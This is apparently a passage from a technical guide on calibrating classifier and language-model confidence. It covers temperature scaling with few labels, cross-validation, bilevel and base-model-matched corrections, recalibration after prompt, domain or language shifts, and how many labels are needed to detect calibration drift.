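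### How loosely a few examples fix a temperature

In the earlier example, every answer has a logit gap of 3, and so a confidence of 0.95, but only 80% of the answers are right. The best temperature is 2.16, but an estimate from ten held-out examples could be very different.

| Right out of ten | Chance of this result | Fitted temperature | Corrected confidence | Log loss on new texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
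| 10 | 11% | falls towards 0 | rises towards 1 | grows without limit |
| 9 | 27% | 1.4 | 0.90 | 0.545 |
| 8 | 30% | 2.2 | 0.80 | 0.500 |
| 7 | 20% | 3.5 | 0.70 | 0.526 |
| 6 | 9% | 7.4 | 0.60 | 0.592 |
| 5 or fewer | 3% | grows without limit | 0.50 | 0.693 |

The fitted temperature varies by a factor of five between six and nine right answers, but every value in that range lowers the log loss below 0.649, its value without a correction. Even a rough estimate of the temperature usually helps when a model is badly overconfident.

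The main danger is that the model gets all ten held-out examples right. Greater confidence then always lowers the loss, so the loss has no minimum and the search pushes the temperature towards zero. Keeping the temperature at 1 or above prevents this. That limit is reasonable for a model trained for many passes on clean labels, because such a model is unlikely to be underconfident.

Something similar may have happened to Laya, the text classifier from the earlier experiments on training set size. Its released version stores a temperature of 0.10 for questions with more than ten possible answers, which would multiply the logits by ten. The software doesn't allow temperatures below 0.5, so it doubles the logits instead. Khan and Misri (2026) measured a mean confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 72% on such questions in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*. They don't explain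 where the stored value came from, but fitting the temperature on examples that the model nearly always got right would produce it.

With more held-out examples, the temperature settles down. If all n examples have the same logit gap and the accuracy is a, its relative standard error is approximately

$$\frac{\text{se}(T)}{T} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,a(1-a)}\;\ln\frac{a}{1-a}}.$$

At 80% accuracy, the standard error of the fitted temperature is 18% of its value with 100 examples and 6% with 1,000. In the 1,000-example case, temperatures within one standard error of the best one run from about 2.0 to 2.3.

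This uncertainty raises the log loss only slightly when a single number is fitted. Fitting k numbers on n examples raises the log loss on new texts by about k/(2n) on average. For a temperature fitted on 100 examples, that is 0.005, while the correction in this example lowers the log loss by 0.149. Fitting a scale and 76 free biases for 77 labels on the same 100 examples would raise it by about 0.39, more than the correction lowers it.

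Khan and Misri used Laya's answers to 1,065 questions, written and labelled by a language model, to test how many labels each recalibration method needs. They grouped the questions by type and number of options, fitted a separate correction for each group and averaged the groups' ECEs. The average was 0.143 before recalibration and 0.089 after fitting each group's temperature on ten labelled examples. Using most of the available labels lowered it only to 0.073. Platt scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression needed about 20, 40 and 80 examples per group to reach comparably low values.

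Some of the remaining 0.073 is probably noise, because one of the four groups has only 25 questions. A perfectly calibrated model could score up to about 0.20 on that group by chance, according to Khan and Misri's simulation.

Laya was overconfident on questions with many options and underconfident on those with three to five, so its calibration used separate temperatures. A single temperature raised the ECE over all questions from 0.073 to 0.173. But dividing 40 labels among four groups leaves only ten for each, so separate temperatures are worth fitting only if there are clear signs that the groups err in opposite directions.

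Two studies of image networks used much larger calibration sets. In *Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers* (2026), ECE after temperature scaling rose from 0.011 with 5,000 calibration images to 0.024 with 250. Two more detailed corrections started at about the same level and rose to 0.034 and 0.035. *Layer-Stack Temperature Scaling* (2022) varied the calibration set between 2% and 10% of the original training data and trained on the rest. A smaller calibration set gave a higher ECE in about 65% of cases, despite the extra training images.

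### Fine-tuning twice to use every label

Estienne and colleagues propose a procedure that uses all the labels for fine-tuning and still fits the temperature on examples the model hasn't seen:

1. Fine-tune a model on 70% of the labelled examples until the training loss stops falling.
2. Run this model on the other 30% and fit a temperature to its probabilities.
3. Go back to the original model and fine-tune it on all the examples, again until the training loss stops falling.
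4. Divide the log probabilities of this second model by the temperature from step 2.

The model from step 1 serves only to find the temperature. It needs to be about as overconfident as the final model, so both runs continue until the loss converges.

The table shows the resulting NCE for the smallest training sets in their experiments with Llama and Qwen. The models in the "correction only" columns were not fine-tuned. Their correction has a single scale and one bias per label, fitted on all the examples.

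| Task and examples | Llama, fine-tuned | Llama, fine-tuned with temperature | Llama, correction only | Qwen, fine-tuned | Qwen, fine-tuned with temperature | Qwen, correction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, 32 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| AG News, 32 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| DBPedia, 56 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| 20 Newsgroups, 80 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
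| Banking77, 154 | 1.05 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.69 |

On Banking77, temperature scaling cut Llama's NCE from 1.05 to 0.50. Early stopping reduced it only to 0.73 and also made the predicted labels worse, whereas temperature scaling doesn't change them. On DBPedia, both models made very few mistakes, so there was little to correct.

The correction still helped with 16 times as many examples. It roughly halved both models' NCE on SST-2 and AG News, for example from 0.38 to 0.19 for Qwen on AG News. On Banking77, where fine-tuning on 2,464 questions had already given good probabilities, it lowered NCE only from 0.13 to 0.11 for Llama and from 0.12 to 0.10 for Qwen.

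Correcting a model without fine-tuning it takes much less compute than fine-tuning, and on 20 Newsgroups and Banking77 it gave Llama a better NCE than fine-tuning without a correction. However, the predicted labels were less accurate, with a normalised error rate on Banking77 of 0.57 with the correction alone and 0.46 with fine-tuning.

### When the procedure makes things worse

Estienne and colleagues conclude that their procedure gives the best results for every task and training size, but their figures for Qwen on SST-2 contradict this. Fine-tuning on 32 reviews worsened Qwen's NCE from 0.32 to 0.45, and the temperature correction worsened it further, to 0.53. Neither step improved the error rate, so a team would have done better to keep the prompted model unchanged.

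The likely reason is that the held-out reviews contained too few mistakes. There were only about ten reviews, and Qwen's error rate was roughly 5.5%, so the chance that it got all ten right is 0.945¹⁰, or 57%. If it did, the best temperature for those reviews makes the model more confident, as in the first row of the earlier table. Llama's error rate was about 9%, which gives a 39% chance of ten right answers. The published figures are medians over nine random draws of the reviews, so it makes sense that the correction harmed Qwen, whose chance is above half, and helped Llama, whose chance is below half.

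This explanation also fits a result from Estienne and colleagues, who found that adding label smoothing to the temperature fit for Llama helped only on SST-2 with the smallest training set. Label smoothing penalises extreme confidence even when every held-out answer is right. A team that finds no mistakes among its held-out examples should therefore keep a temperature of 1 or collect more labels.

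With 512 reviews, the procedure lowered Qwen's NCE from 0.40 to 0.20. But correction without fine-tuning also reached 0.20, with a normalised error rate of 0.11, compared with 0.10 after fine-tuning. If a prompted model already does a task well, a few hundred labels may be better used for correcting it than for fine-tuning it.

### Why the bias matters only before fine-tuning

For models without fine-tuning, temperature scaling worked significantly worse than a correction that also included bias terms. Bias terms alone gave results between the two. Estienne and colleagues attribute this to prompted models' predictions reflecting the wrong class frequencies, which temperature scaling can't correct.

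After fine-tuning, temperature scaling consistently beat both vector scaling and the version with a single scale and a bias for each label, even when those two were regularized with label smoothing. Fine-tuning on log loss already removes most of a model's bias towards particular labels. If the model's average probability for "Sports" were higher than the share of sports articles in its training set, lowering that label's score slightly would reduce the training loss. The remaining error is overconfidence from overfitting, which temperature scaling can reduce with a single parameter.

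Fitting the biases also requires labelled examples that a small project doesn't have. On Banking77, the 46 or so held-out questions leave at least 31 of the 77 labels without an example. Minimising log loss pushes the bias of a missing label towards minus infinity, which pushes its predicted probability towards zero even when a customer asks that question.

### Whether the temperature suits the retrained model

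The procedure assumes that a temperature fitted to the first model also suits the second. The second model trains on 43% more examples, so it should make fewer mistakes on new texts. The saved temperature is therefore probably a little too high.

For Llama, this error seems to have been acceptable. Estienne and colleagues found that the corrected models' relative calibration loss was below 0.2 in every case, so less than a fifth of their log loss still came from miscalibration. The mismatch between the two models can account for only part of the remaining miscalibration.

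The assumption fails if the two models have different training histories. *Train Smarter, Not Harder* (2026) studied active learning, in which people label new examples in rounds and the model is retrained after each one. A DistilBERT text classifier needed an average temperature of 0.97 when each round restarted from the pre-trained weights, and 2.29 when it continued from the previous round's weights. For an answer with a logit gap of 3, those temperatures give confidences of 0.96 and 0.79. In step 3, a team should therefore start from the original model again, with the same learning rate and stopping rule as in step 1, instead of training the existing model further on the held-out examples.

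A team can avoid the assumption by using the first model. The developers of a specialised version of Laya had trained it on all 1,200 available cases, which left no unseen data for fitting a temperature. To study its calibration, *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) trained a replacement on 960 cases and kept 240 for fitting temperatures and thresholds. With 1,200 cases, it may be worth giving up a fifth of the training data to fit a temperature to the model in use. With 32 or 154 examples, the loss of accuracy would be larger.

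### Cross-validation

Cross-validation provides a held-out prediction for every labelled example. In the five-fold version, the team divides its examples into five parts and fine-tunes five models, each on four of the parts. Each model then makes predictions on the part left out of its training. The team pools these predictions, fits one temperature to all of them, and applies it to a final model trained on all the examples.

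Five-fold cross-validation on 32 reviews gives 32 held-out predictions instead of about ten. At Qwen's error rate, the chance that none of them is a mistake falls from 57% to 16%. The five models also train on 80% of the data rather than 70%, so they are more like the final model. This requires six fine-tuning runs instead of two, which is manageable with LoRA on a few dozen texts. The temperature still comes from different models than the final one, so all the runs need the same settings.

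The benefit is clearer for flexible corrections. *Residual Calibration via Local Feature-Space Refinement* (2026) tested a two-stage correction that starts with decision trees, using 200 labelled examples and averaging over 20 repetitions.

| Use of the 200 examples | ECE | Log loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them for both stages | 0.332 | 1.388 | 64.9% |
| Half for each stage | 0.096 | 0.620 | 68.2% |
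| Five-fold cross-validation between the stages | 0.076 | 0.595 | 70.2% |

Most of the improvement came from not reusing the same examples, and cross-validation added a smaller gain by not losing half the data. The differences would be much smaller for temperature scaling on an unchanged model, because a temperature can't memorise 200 examples the way decision trees can. They matter more for fine-tuning, which also memorises its examples.

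### Training so that less correction is needed

The simplest way to reduce overconfidence is to train for fewer passes. Estienne and colleagues instead advise training until the loss converges and correcting afterwards, and a theoretical argument supports them. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) shows that in regularised logistic regression, miscalibration and refinement error (the rest of the log loss) are lowest at different penalty strengths. Stopping when the total validation loss is lowest is therefore a compromise between the two. The paper recommends stopping when refinement error is lowest and recalibrating afterwards.

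*On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022) reports a similar result in a related setting. Choosing the penalty that gave the fewest errors and then applying temperature scaling produced the lowest error rate and a calibration error of around 0.1%.

Both arguments assume that the later correction works well. It may not with only ten held-out examples, as Qwen's results on SST-2 show. A team with only a few dozen labels should prefer short training. A team with several hundred can train longer if this improves accuracy, and then fit a temperature.

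Label smoothing also lowers confidence during training, but it can damage a language model's other abilities. In a 2026 study of a more elaborate alternative, Jin, Wang and colleagues used smoothed labels to fine-tune four post-trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. The models' average accuracy on five other benchmarks fell by about 14 points. That may not matter to a team that needs the model for only one task.

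**Ensembles** need no held-out labels. The team fine-tunes several models with different random seeds or subsets of the data and averages their probabilities. If five models give "positive" probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.21, the average is 0.82. Disagreement lowers the confidence, but averaging doesn't help when all five models make the same confident mistake. The five models from cross-validation can serve as an ensemble without further training, though each new text must be run through all five.

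**Bayesian LoRA** serves the same purpose with one training run. It estimates a range of plausible values for the small added matrices and averages the predictions over that range. With few examples the range is wide, so the predictions should be less confident. *Fine-Tuning with Uncertainty-Aware Priors Makes Vision and Language Foundation Models More Reliable* uses a related method, which favours weights that make the model uncertain about inputs unlike the training data. The paper reports significantly better calibration on image and text classification.

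### Bilevel optimisation

The alternative that Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, propose is to put the correction inside the training loss. Their method nests one optimisation inside another. The inner one fine-tunes the model's weights θ on labelled examples, with a scale and a shift for each token's logit in the loss. The outer one adjusts these scales and shifts, together written α, to make the model as uncertain as possible on m held-out inputs:

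$$\max_{\alpha}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} H\bigl(f_{\alpha,\theta(\alpha)}(\cdot \mid x_i)\bigr), \qquad \theta(\alpha) = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \text{training log loss}(\theta, \alpha),$$

where f gives the model's probabilities and H is their entropy. The outer step uses no labels. An exact solution would be too expensive for a large model, so the program approximates the inner optimum with a few training steps.

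The next table gives ECE on multiple-choice questions. In the "same source" columns, the methods used 2,000 training and 1,000 calibration questions from the same dataset as the test questions. In the "other source" columns, they used only general instructions and answers.

| Model | Temperature, same source | Label smoothing, same source | Bilevel, same source | Uncorrected, other source | Temperature, other source | Bilevel, other source |
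|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.022 | 0.050 | 0.175 | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.105 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.029 | 0.065 | 0.038 | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.059 | 0.051 | 0.086 | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.088 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.056 | 0.190 | 0.253 | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.082 |

Temperature scaling had a lower ECE than the bilevel method on all four models when labelled questions from the right source were available. When they weren't, the bilevel method did best on three of the four, but part of its success with Mistral came with a drop in accuracy from 59.8% to 51.6%.

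Jin and colleagues did not test temperature scaling on the fine-tuned models, which is the option a small project would most likely choose. They applied it only to the original models. A version of Llama fine-tuned with a simple entropy penalty reached 74.2% accuracy, compared with 68.1% for the bilevel method and 66.8% for the original model. Its ECE was 0.213, which temperature scaling could probably have reduced. The method also needs some labels. Maximum entropy has no natural stopping point short of complete uncertainty, and Jin and colleagues chose the settings with the lowest ECE, which can't be measured without labelled examples.

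### LoRA in federated CLIP

Which weights are trained also affects how much miscalibration there is to correct. Singha, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2025), in *How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?*, used federated learning to fine-tune CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In federated learning, many data owners (clients) train copies of a model on their own data and share only the trained weights, which a server averages. The usual approach keeps CLIP fixed and trains a few vectors that replace words in its prompt.

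On CIFAR-100 divided among 100 clients, LoRA reached an accuracy of 83.7% and an ECE of 6.7%. Among four prompt-training methods, the highest accuracy was 74.8% and the lowest ECE was 8.9%. Two training losses designed for calibration hardly changed LoRA's ECE. When Singha and colleagues varied the temperature over a wide range, LoRA and a variant of it had the lowest and most stable ECE. They conclude that these methods depend less on a correction fitted to each dataset.

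Much of the 6.7% ECE may be noise, because Singha and colleagues computed ECE separately for each client and averaged the results. If the 10,000 test images were divided among the 100 clients, each had about 100. With that few images, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 7%, assuming ten equally full bins and a confidence of 0.9. That would explain why neither the calibration losses nor moderate temperatures made much difference. It would also explain part of the gap between ordinary and federated training, where the ECE of one prompt-training method rose from 1.9% to 9.3%. The study supports using LoRA to improve accuracy without worsening calibration, but it is weak evidence that a text model fine-tuned with LoRA needs no temperature scaling, and Estienne and colleagues' models, which also used LoRA, clearly needed it.

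### Borrowing confidence from the base model

A team that uses a post-trained model without fine-tuning it can calibrate it against its base version instead of labels. Base models are often well calibrated, so Luo and colleagues choose the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's on unlabelled questions.

Suppose a question has two options, A and B, and the post-trained model gives A a probability of 0.95 while the base model gives it 0.70. A temperature of 3.5 lowers the post-trained model's probability to match. If the base model gives A only 0.40, no temperature can produce a match, because raising the temperature can't bring the post-trained model's probability for A below 0.50. Many such questions would push the fitted temperature far too high. An earlier method therefore ignored every question on which the two models chose different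 answers.

SupportCal keeps those questions but gives them less weight:

$$\hat T = \arg\min_{T>0} \sum_n w_n\, D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p_n^{\text{base}} \,\big\|\, \text{softmax}(z_n/T)\bigr).$$

Here z_n are the post-trained model's logits, and D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. The weight w_n is 1 if the base and post-trained models agree. Otherwise it is the product of two ratios. The first is the base model's probability for the post-trained model's answer divided by its probability for its own most probable answer. The second is the average of the same ratio in one to four other base models. In the example, the first ratio is 0.40/0.60, or 0.67. If the second is 0.50, the question gets a weight of 0.33.

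On medical exam questions, SupportCal lowered the average ECE of 12 post-trained models from 31.9 points to 5.1. On mathematics problems, it lowered the average for seven models from 26.4 to 5.7. Ignoring all disagreements lowered these averages to 6.7 and 7.8, respectively, so most of the improvement comes from using the base model.

SupportCal did much worse on classifying the sentiment of tweets, where the average ECE after correction was still about 15 points. A prompted base model may be badly calibrated on this task, for example because it is biased towards certain label words, and SupportCal copies the base model's confidence. It also isn't designed for a model fine-tuned on a team's own task. Such a model is usually more accurate than the prompted base model, so matching the base model's confidence would tend to make it underconfident. Luo and colleagues don't compare SupportCal with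 a temperature fitted on labelled questions, so it is unclear how many labels it can replace.

Thermometer, the earlier method that predicts a temperature from unlabelled texts, is another option. *Thermometer* (2024) recommends the method over ordinary temperature scaling when labels are scarce, and reports that its calibration improved as it was trained on more tasks.

A team can use its few labels to check a temperature obtained either way. With 50 labelled texts and an accuracy of 80%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about six points. A sample of that size is enough to detect a model that is still 20 points overconfident, but not to choose between two corrections that differ by three points.

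## When a fitted correction stops working

A correction learns how often the model was right at each level of confidence on one calibration set. If the texts come from several groups, such as topics or languages, that frequency is an average over the groups:

$$P(\text{right} \mid s) = \sum_g P(g \mid s)\,P(\text{right} \mid s, g),$$

where s is the model's confidence and g the group. The correction stops fitting when the mix of groups changes, or when the model's accuracy at a given confidence changes within a group. A new prompt or model version can change both.

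### Two groups that cancel each other out

Suppose half of a company's complaints are about billing and half are about technical faults. A classifier assigns 80% confidence to every answer but is right on 70% of the billing complaints and 90% of the technical ones. It is therefore overconfident by ten points on billing complaints and underconfident by ten points on technical ones.

| Temperature | Confidence, billing | Confidence, technical | ECE, pooled | ECE, billing | ECE, technical | Log loss |
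|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.500 |
| 1.64 for both | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.526 |
| 0.63 for both | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.545 |
| 1.64 and 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.468 |

The best single temperature is 1, so temperature scaling changes nothing. Isotonic regression can't help either, because it also gives the same output for every answer with 80% confidence. Only a correction that uses the type of complaint can calibrate both groups.

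The pooled result also depends on the mix of complaints. If billing complaints grow to 80% of the total, accuracy falls to 74% and the classifier becomes overconfident by six points, even though the model and the complaints within each type are the same as before.

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested what happens when a set of science questions gets harder. They set a confidence threshold meant to keep Qwen3-4B's error rate below 10% on the questions it answered. When hard questions rose from a third to half of the test set, the average error rate rose from 7.0% to 9.9%, and the share of trials over the limit rose from 11% to 47%. Defining "hard" by the model's own confidence exaggerated the effect. When they used another model's confidence instead, 31% of trials exceeded the limit.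 Their method, which sets thresholds by group, stayed within the limit, but a single threshold did about as well when the model answered equally few questions.

### Hidden groups in real models

*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) defines a model as multicalibrated with respect to a list of groups if it is calibrated within every group, even where the groups overlap. A team can check this only for groups it has thought of and labelled.

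Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024), in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, found that LLaMA-65B had a lower ECE on all 57 subjects of MMLU together than on most subjects separately. They attribute this to overconfidence in some subjects cancelling underconfidence in others, but sampling noise would produce the same pattern. MMLU has about 250 test questions per subject, and on that many questions, a perfectly calibrated model with a confidence of 0.7 would have an average ECE of about 0.07 using ten bins. They report the same finding on XNLI, a sentence inference dataset with larger groups.

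One remedy is a second language model that reads 20 unlabelled questions from a slice of the data, such as a mixture of biology and history, and predicts the slice's precision curve, which gives the share of right answers above each confidence threshold. If it predicts 90% precision for the 100 answers above 0.8 and 95% for the 60 answers above 0.9, then 90 and 57 answers should be right, respectively. That leaves 33 right answers among the 40 between the two thresholds, so the corrected confidence for those 40 is 33/40, or 0.825.

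The table shows average ECE on new slices. The "20 labels" column uses a temperature chosen on 20 labelled examples from the slice.

| Model and dataset | No correction | Temperature, 20 labels | Temperature, all training data | Predicted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L, XNLI | 0.059 | 0.094 | 0.057 | 0.045 |
| PaLM 2-L, MMLU | 0.063 | 0.079 | 0.063 | 0.053 |
| LLaMA-65B, MMLU | 0.109 | 0.120 | 0.099 | 0.074 |

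The temperature chosen with 20 labels was worse than no correction in every row. Accuracy measured on so few labels has a standard error of around ten points, which is larger than most of the errors the temperature was meant to correct. Li and colleagues also chose the temperature with the lowest ECE instead of the lowest log loss. With ten bins, 20 examples leave about two per bin, and accuracy on two examples can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so luck largely determines which temperature has the lowest ECE. The result is therefore weak evidence against fitting a temperature by log loss on a few labels when a model is badly overconfident. That method worked for Laya with ten labels per group.

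The second model can predict the curve without labels from the new slice, but it was trained on 20,000 artificial slices built from labelled questions. A small project would have to find a suitable recalibrator that has already been trained.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, searched for miscalibrated regions without a list of groups. They trained a small network to place inputs with similar calibration errors near each other, then estimated the error at an input x from labelled examples nearby:

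$$\hat\delta(x) = \frac{\sum_i K(x, x_i)\,(y_i - f_i)}{\sum_i K(x, x_i)},$$

where y_i is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, f_i is the confidence, and the weight K shrinks with distance. A negative result means overconfidence.

They applied this method to 12 base models on four datasets and found an overconfident region and an underconfident region for each combination. In 18 of the 48 combinations, smooth ECE in the worse region was at least 0.06 higher than overall, and that region held 41% of the test examples on average. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression lowered the overall error but often made calibration worse in regions that were already well calibrated. In several model families, the differences between regions grew with model size, so larger models still need to be checked region by region.

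### Changing the prompt after calibration

*A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* tested how well a temperature fitted on one prompt works on another. It compared three ways of fitting the temperature for LLaMA-7B. The table gives ECE on SST-2 film reviews.

| Temperature fitted | No examples | 1 example | 4 examples | 8 examples | Average over six prompt sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
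| None | 0.038 | 0.098 | 0.124 | 0.064 | 0.099 |
| Once, without in-context examples | 0.026 | 0.157 | 0.282 | 0.222 | 0.205 |
| Once per number of examples | 0.026 | 0.104 | 0.087 | 0.035 | 0.076 |
| Once per exact prompt | 0.027 | 0.079 | 0.051 | 0.030 | 0.049 |

The temperature fitted to the prompt without examples doubled the average ECE when applied to the prompt with four examples. Without examples, the model was right about half the time, so the best temperature pushed its confidence towards 50%. With four examples, it was right on about 92% of reviews, and its uncorrected ECE was higher than its error rate, so it must have been underconfident on some of them. Lowering its confidence made that underconfidence worse.

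Even with the number of examples fixed, fitting a separate temperature for each exact prompt worked better than using a shared one. The pattern was much weaker on the other three datasets, where the two shared temperatures raised or lowered the average ECE by at most 0.012. Prompt-specific temperatures still gave the lowest average ECE on all three. LLaMA-7B is an old base model, so the size of the effect may differ in current models.

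The same problem appeared in a more recent test, in which Salem and colleagues set a confidence threshold for Qwen3-4B under a standard prompt and reused it under two others. With formal wording, the error rate among answered questions barely changed, from 7.3% to 7.8%. With a prompt that asked for reasoning, it rose to 20.3%, twice the limit. A new threshold lowered it to 6.7%, but the model then answered only 36% of the questions instead of 67%. Searching for one prompt that is always well calibrated probably won't help, because Kumar and colleagues found no prompt style that was consistently best across models and datasets.

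A team should therefore settle the prompt before it fits a correction, and treat any later edit as a new model. If the system picks different in-context examples for each text, the team cannot fit a temperature for each exact prompt. The closest substitute is to fit one temperature on labelled texts, with the in-context examples for each text picked in the same way.

### New domains

A model's in-domain calibration is a poor guide to its calibration in other domains. Dan and Roth (2021), in *On the Effects of Transformer Size on In- and Out-of-Domain Calibration*, fine-tuned BERT models of several sizes on SNLI, whose sentence pairs describe everyday scenes, and tested them on MNLI, which covers many genres. The table gives ECE, with temperatures fitted on SNLI.

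| Model | SNLI, uncorrected | SNLI, temperature | MNLI, uncorrected | MNLI, temperature | MNLI, label smoothing | Accuracy, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 2.6% | 1.1% | 19.6% | 18.3% | 3.7% | 48% |
| 8 layers | 4.5% | 1.4% | 15.4% | 9.4% | 6.9% | 63% |
| 12 layers (BERT-base) | 2.7% | 1.3% | 7.3% | 4.1% | 5.0% | 70% |

The smallest model was as well calibrated as BERT-base on SNLI but far worse on MNLI. The temperature fitted on SNLI hardly helped on MNLI because it was only large enough to correct an error of 2.6 points. Models trained with label smoothing, which lowers confidence everywhere, were much better calibrated on MNLI, although temperature scaling worked better on SNLI. In a second test, temperatures fitted on paired questions lowered ECE on paired tweets by at most two points for any model.

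Mohta and Raffel (2021) found in *The Impact of Domain Shift on the Calibration of Fine-Tuned Models* that pre-training improves calibration less when the fine-tuning task comes from a different domain than the pre-training data. A team with unusual texts may therefore also get less of this benefit. The mismatch exists from the start, so a correction fitted on the team's own texts can still account for it.

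Newer studies haven't found a correction that works on all kinds of data. *Where Are We with Calibration Under Dataset Shift in Image Classification?* reports that improving calibration on shifted data often worsens it on the original data, including for models fine-tuned from large pre-trained ones. Methods designed for shifted data did not necessarily beat simpler corrections. When Jin and colleagues tested language models, a temperature fitted on general instructions left Mistral 7B overconfident on multiple-choice questions, especially in its most confident answers.

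### New languages: a temperature or more fine-tuning

A company that moves into a new country may have a few hundred labels in the new language and must decide how to use them. Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the multilingual encoders XLM-R and mBERT on English examples, then used 100 to 2,500 labels per target language either to fit a temperature or to continue fine-tuning (*On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models*). The table shows averages over all languages except English.

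| Task, labels per language | Model | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, English temperature | ECE, target-language temperature | ECE, more fine-tuning | Accuracy before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, 2,500 | XLM-R | 13.3% | 6.7% | 5.4% | 7.7% | 74.9%, 79.4% |
| XNLI, 2,500 | mBERT | 12.3% | 6.3% | 4.8% | 3.1% | 56.7%, 60.6% |
| Product reviews, 2,500 | XLM-R | 9.7% | 4.2% | 3.6% | 2.5% | 57.7%, 59.4% |
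| Product reviews, 2,500 | mBERT | 11.1% | 6.1% | 4.6% | 2.1% | 42.9%, 49.6% |
| XCOPA (cause and effect), 100 | XLM-R | 20.1% | 16.0% | 16.0% | 8.9% | 74.3%, 67.2% |
| XCOPA (cause and effect), 100 | mBERT | 23.5% | 20.0% | 20.1% | 3.8% | 54.5%, 53.0% |

With 2,500 labels, more fine-tuning raised accuracy in all four cases and gave the lower ECE in three. With 100 labels, it lowered accuracy, by seven points for XLM-R. Ahuja and colleagues therefore recommend fitting a temperature when labels are very scarce and fine-tuning further otherwise, with label smoothing in both cases. They found that about 500 labels were enough to fit the temperature on XNLI. They did not test fine-tuning on some of the labels and fitting a temperature on the rest, which might combine the benefits.

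The XCOPA temperatures look faulty. Even in English, where the fitting and test data matched, they reduced XLM-R's ECE only from 14.5% to 12.3%. A temperature search that stopped too early would explain this, so these results are poor evidence that fitting a temperature takes more than 100 labels.

The English temperature alone achieved most of the reduction in ECE on XNLI and the product reviews, but mBERT's highest ECE for any language on XNLI fell only from 45% (for Thai) to 37%. For XLM-R, ECE on most tasks was higher in languages with less pre-training data or with grammar less like English.

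The direction of the error can also change between languages. LLaMA3 was well calibrated in English but mostly underconfident in other languages. Zhou and colleagues suspect that training mostly on English shapes the final layer, and they propose reading confidence from intermediate layers chosen for each language, which requires access to the model's internal state.

### Which changes call for refitting

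When the model or prompt changes but the incoming texts don't, a team can run its old calibration examples through the new system and refit the correction without new labels. This works only if those examples weren't used in training or in the prompt. If the incoming texts change, the old examples no longer represent them.

| Change | Response | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, numerical precision or supplier's version | Refit | Old calibration set, run again |
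| New prompt, in-context examples, label words or readout | Refit | Old calibration set, run again |
| Different class frequencies, with similar texts within each class | Multiply each label's probability by its new frequency divided by its old one, then renormalise | None if the new frequencies are known |
| Different mix of known groups | Check each group | Fresh ones for groups with few old labels |
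| New language, topic or source | Test, then refit if necessary | Fresh ones from the new source |
| Different cost of a mistake | Change the threshold for action and keep the correction | None |

The table includes numerical precision because companies often compress models to 8 or 4 bits to save money. Salem and colleagues recommend refitting after such a change, but they set a new threshold at every precision, so they did not measure how well an old threshold would perform.

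After a change of domain, using only the new labels can be better than pooling them with the old ones. When Salem and colleagues moved Llama 3.1 8B from one set of exam questions to another, a threshold set with 500 new labels let it answer 70% of questions. Adding the old labels reduced this to 42%, because the old questions were harder. With 25 new labels and no old ones, it could answer none, since even 25 right answers in a row aren't enough to show with 95% certainty that the error rate is below 10%.

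### How many fresh labels reveal a gap

Monitoring starts with the difference between mean confidence and accuracy on a random sample of recent texts. The sample must include high-confidence codes, because if people check only the codes below 90% confidence, their checks don't measure accuracy on the rest.

For a test with a 5% false alarm rate that detects a real gap d in 80% of cases, the number of labels is approximately

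$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,a(1-a)}{d^2},$$

where a is the accuracy.

| Gap to detect | 60% accuracy | 80% accuracy | 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 190 | 130 | 70 |
| 5 points | 750 | 500 | 280 |
| 3 points | 2,100 | 1,400 | 790 |
| 2 points | 4,700 | 3,100 | 1,800 |

The team needs somewhat fewer labels when confidence varies between texts. These numbers apply to each group the team wants to check. In the complaints example, no number of pooled labels would reveal a gap, but checking the groups separately would reveal it with about 170 labeled billing complaints and 70 technical ones.

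Repeating the test every month raises the risk of a false alarm. In simulations for *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026), running ten tests at the 5% level and acting as soon as any of them was significant gave a false alarm rate of 21%. Testing at 0.5% each time reduced it to 3%, but by the formula above this requires about 70% more labels per test. In the same simulations, with a larger stream of labels, the test detected an overfitted model in 99% of runs after 2,000 patients. That model needed a temperature of 1.25, which would lower a confidence of 90% to 85%.

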